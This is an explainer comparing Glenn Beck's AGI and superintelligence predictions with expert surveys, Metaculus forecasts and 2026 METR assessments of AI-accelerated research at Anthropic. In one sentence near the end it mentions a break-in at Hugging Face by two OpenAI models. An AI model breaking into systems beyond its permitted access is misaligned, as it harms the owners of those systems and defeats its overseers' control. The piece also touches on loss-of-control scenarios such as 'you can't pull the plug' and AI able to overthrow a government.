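Beck also consulted Grok, Musk's chatbot. In Blaze Media's *Blood chilling Glenn Beck asked Grok 3 AI about its future*, he asked how much it had grown up in twelve hours if it was a teenager at the start. Grok replied that it might have gone from 15 to "20 or 25". That answer only extended Beck's metaphor, because a released model doesn't mature by the hour as people use it. When he asked how long it would take to become smarter than the average human, Grok gave a vague answer about not climbing a ladder toward a human benchmark.

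### Do the sources' interests matter?

Most of these people make money from AI. Musk's company was charging up to $300 a month for Grok 4, Ellison's rents out computing power, and Schmidt and Andreessen invest in AI companies. Critics argue that such people gain from short timelines, because investors are more willing to pay for enormous data centers if they think AGI is two years away rather than twenty. Beck has a stake too. In the broadcast about Schmidt, he said he was working on an AI project with two teams in opposite hemispheres, who swapped shifts so the work never stopped.

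People inside AI companies haven't made reliable one-year forecasts, even though they see systems months before the public does. This early access is the usual reason given for trusting their forecasts, and it should help them predict the next model. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy lists two failed predictions for 2025 alongside Musk's, both by men who had access to unreleased models. Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AIs to enter the workforce, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 percent of all code by the end of the year.

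A better reply is that people with less to gain have also moved their forecasts to earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that many experts lengthened their timelines and then shortened them again in 2026. One of its examples is the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later said that they were "rocking the profession". The program also gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible.

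A forecaster's stake in short timelines is a reason to check their record, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. This group's forecasts have been too early by a year or more. But if Brown remembers 2019 correctly, the industry's experts may have been too late by much more than that. It seems sensible to assume somewhat later dates than this group predicts rather than ignore its forecasts.

### Which skeptics has Beck's audience heard?

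Beck mentions disagreement, usually briefly. In the Q* broadcast he mentioned people who think AGI will never arrive, but didn't name them or give their reasons. In the Brown interview, the dates 2035 and 2040 came up only as forecasts that Brown had improved on.

He has given more time to Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence. In Blaze Media's *Max Tegmark tells Glenn Beck how we halt the AI overlords*, Tegmark says that industry lobbyists call AI unstoppable as a "psy-op trick", and points out that the world could have cloned humans but chose not to. Beck signed his petition and urged listeners to do the same. Tegmark was disputing that ASI has to come, though, and not how soon it could.

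Beck was most skeptical about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Musk said might be the beginning of the singularity. According to an automated summary of the broadcast from The Glenn Beck Program, Beck cited the researcher Harlan Stewart, who considered Moltbook a badly designed experiment that did not prove AI was conscious. Beck sided with Stewart over Musk, telling his audience, "Don't mistake output for agency."

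Neither Tegmark nor Stewart was arguing that AGI is a long way off, but the foundation that made the test Beck's program cited in July 2025 does give a reason to doubt that it is close. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's models reason well only in fields that their training covers thoroughly and where a computer can check exactly whether an answer is right. People can reason about things they know little about, and the foundation considers this difference a key reason why even the latest models fall short of AGI.

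## How do his dates compare with expert forecasts, and which have come due?

Since 2012, Beck's dates for AGI have been at least a decade earlier than the medians in the main surveys of AI experts. By late 2026, some well-known forecasters had moved their own dates close to his date of 2028, or earlier. His shorter-range predictions are harder to score because, for most of them, he hasn't said what would count as failure.

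### The surveys of the 2010s

Kurzweil repeated his date of 2029 on Beck's network in November 2012. That month, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom began surveying experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when to expect about human-level AI, defined as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. The median reply gave a 10 percent chance by 2022 and even odds by 2040, so 2029 was early but well within the range of expert opinion.

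This sample probably leaned toward early dates. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences Müller and Bostrom helped run, and the largest group had attended AGI meetings in Oxford. Of the hundred most-cited AI authors, only 29 replied, and their median date was 2050. Müller and Bostrom also report a 2006 poll at Dartmouth College in which 100 of 123 people thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

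The next large survey set a higher standard and produced a later date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports forecasts that 352 machine-learning researchers gave in May and June 2016 for when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10 percent chance by 2025. A year and a half later, Beck told listeners that the leap to AGI "is any time now".

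His claim that ASI would follow within hours was even further from expert opinion. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of the first milestone. The median for a two-year jump was also 10 percent in the 2016 survey and its 2022 and 2023 successors. But many researchers took the mechanism behind his claim seriously. In those last three surveys, the median answer gave roughly even odds that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. Beck's more cautious remark in May 2018, that nobody knew how long it would take, was much closer to the researchers' views.

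### How much depends on the question

Beck gave his own estimate of five years in late November 2023. That fall, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, about 15 percent of those they contacted, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of these, 1,714 answered the question about when machines could do every task better than humans. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of this by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the previous year's forecast.

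Beck's five years end in late November 2028, about 19 years before that median. The researchers did not rule out his date, since they gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, and the chance by the end of 2028 must be at least as high. Beck was also using an easier milestone, because the OpenAI definition he read out that day covers only most economically valuable work, while the survey's covers every task.

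The 19-year estimate also depends on how the survey asked the question. Half the researchers named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the milestone. The other half gave the chance of reaching it by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both formats describe the same forecast, but the first produced a 50 percent chance within 17 years and the second within 34.

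A smaller group of 774 answered a question about occupations rather than tasks, estimating when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

| What the 2023 survey asked about | Even odds by | Years after Beck's date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, with researchers naming the years | 2040 | 12 |
| Every task, both formats combined | 2047 | 19 |
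| Every task, with researchers naming the chances | 2057 | 29 |
| Every occupation | 2116 | 88 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two forecasts are 69 years apart, but they offer several possible reasons. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made their forecasts later. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. The gap is unlikely to be a fluke, because it also appeared in 2016 and 2022.

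Researchers can also misjudge which tasks are hard for AI. The jobs they most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but an AI solved one in 88 hours in the fall of 2026, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). This is good evidence that the survey's dates are too late for work a computer can check, but weaker evidence about other work.

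Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and be scored on their accuracy, were closer to Beck. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that in mid-2023 they expected a weak form of human-like AI in January 2026, about 25 years sooner than they had expected in early 2020. Beck's date was almost three years later than theirs, though he probably had something more capable in mind.

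### Forecasts in late 2026

The latest expert medians are still far from Beck's date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts a panel made in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a system on the market must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047.

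Without the assumption, these forecasts are later. Eighty percent of 25 percent is 20 percent, so the experts gave roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039 and a two-in-five chance by 2050. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but the chance by late 2028 must be well under one in five.

The panel's forecast may be too late. Müller and Bostrom warned that AI forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years away, no matter when they are made. The panel's date of 2050 was 24 years away, as was the 2023 survey's date of 2047. The panel may also have underestimated near-term progress. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success, based on how long a human expert would need. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours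 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Metaculus' forecast for general AI has moved much closer to Beck's date. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires more than Metaculus' question about weak AGI. According to Manifold's copy, the AI has to pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it, and it needs robotic skills, which none of Beck's definitions mentions. In late October 2025, the median forecast was June 2033, and the middle half ran from October 2028 to June 2045. Beck's deadline fell just inside that range, so the forecasters were giving him a little over one chance in four. By November 2026, the median was 15 April 2030, less than a year and a half after his deadline.

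Beck made his most urgent predictions in 2025, while nearly all the individual forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* who changed their dates that year moved them later.

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates much earlier, partly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

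The estimate is rough. Depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) now expect AI to be better than the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year on the current path (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Earlier in the year, Patel had put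 superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

Patel starts with mathematics, where today's AI is good at attacking well-defined problems with great persistence and ideas borrowed from neighboring fields, but has shown little sign of posing deep new questions. He thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and can use it without a theory of why it does.

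Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, and that an AI that excels at AI research might still need data from the outside world before it could excel at everything else. Someone who already expected such a bottleneck has no reason to abandon that view because Anthropic is working faster. The objection seems right about what METR measured, but it leaves open how long the bottleneck would last. The economist Noah Smith also points to a September guest post by Ramez Naam arguing that an intelligence explosion is not imminent (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*).

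Two forecasters have debated a deadline almost identical to Beck's. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts that chance above 50 percent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

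The heads of AI companies tend to give early dates. Musk's date for AGI was 2026, according to Blaze Media, and Sam Altman said OpenAI will have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to an October 2025 TechCrunch headline. Beck's date of late 2028 is later than Musk's and Kokotajlo's, a little earlier than the Metaculus median, and decades earlier than the expert panel's. It is much less unusual now than it was in 2023, because other forecasters have moved toward it.

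### Was AI improving itself by May 2026?

In late May 2025, Beck said machines would start improving themselves "without us" within a year. When that year ended, people were still in charge of most AI research and development. Anthropic depends heavily on its model Claude, but the company's own figures, which Patel cites, show that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August 2026, three months after Beck's deadline. That share was under 1 percent in February.

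The effect on progress was also small at the time. Lifland and colleagues estimate that, by November 2026, AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This fits METR's numbers because, if the causes multiply, 80 percent of a doubling is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74. For May 2026, the month of Beck's deadline, one version of their model uses a speed-up of only 1.2 times.

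Taken literally, Beck's prediction was wrong, but it was closer than many experts would have expected. In the 2016 survey, researchers put the automation of their own jobs between 80 and 124 years away, depending on the region where they had studied. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive that Lifland and colleagues had run in the summer of 2026, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

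METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July, seven weeks after Beck's deadline. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Later in the broadcast, Beck said more softly that self-improvement "could happen within the next 12 months", which was a reasonable warning.

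Beck also told listeners that once self-improvement starts, "you can't pull the plug" (The Glenn Beck Program). Christiano evidently disagrees, because in November 2026 he urged the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. METR found a gradual acceleration at Anthropic over many months, which gives people more time to react than the overnight leap Beck describes.

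### Does everyone have an AI agent?

Beck's first prediction about agents came true. In February 2025 he said that they would "become reality this year", and OpenAI released one in July. According to Blaze Media, Altman said at the time that OpenAI would warn users heavily because it could not anticipate everything that might go wrong. The release still fulfills the prediction because Beck had not said how well agents would work.

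His next prediction was much more ambitious. He expected agents to be part of life for "just about everyone" by about July 2026. Testing this would require knowing how many people let an AI book their trips, send their emails or spend their money. The number of chatbot users would be a poor substitute, since someone can ask a chatbot questions every day without letting it do any of those things. The clearest signs of heavy use come from inside AI companies. Patel reports that the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. These researchers are far from typical users, so the figures are little evidence of how widely the public uses agents.

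The prediction was probably wrong if "just about everyone" has its usual meaning. Beck may have meant it loosely, since he also said that everybody had an iPhone within 18 months, though most Americans still had no smartphone 18 months after the iPhone went on sale in 2007.

The version due at Christmas 2026 is easier to meet, because agents only have to be "a standard technology". If that means a feature that big AI companies routinely offer, the prediction has already come true. But Blaze Media describes assistants that negotiate deals and finish whole tasks "while you do literally nothing", and it is much less clear that most people would trust an AI to do that, even if it could.

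### Predictions too vague to judge

Beck claimed that the 18 months from March 2025 "will change everything," and that period ended in about September 2026. The claim can't be judged right or wrong because he never said what would change or by how much. The mathematics and the speed-up at Anthropic could be cited as evidence for it, and the fact that most people still had the same jobs and routines as evidence against it. His prediction of a "vastly different" world by June 2027 is also too vague to test.

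The warning that things would "get really weird" doesn't show much foresight either, because so many events would count as weird. The break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models is one of them.

One could test whether workers who ignored AI were "left in the dust", for instance by comparing their pay with that of similar workers who used it. But Beck gave no measure, and his range of 18 to 36 months leaves the prediction open until February 2028.

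Beck's January 2018 prediction of "any time now" is also vague, but by any ordinary reading it was wrong. Even if Marc Andreessen is right that the chatbots of spring 2026 were already AGI, they arrived more than eight years after Beck said it.

Beck's five-year estimate from 2023 comes due in 2028, but whether it proves correct may depend on which of his definitions people use. An AI could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting the stricter one he gave in 2026.
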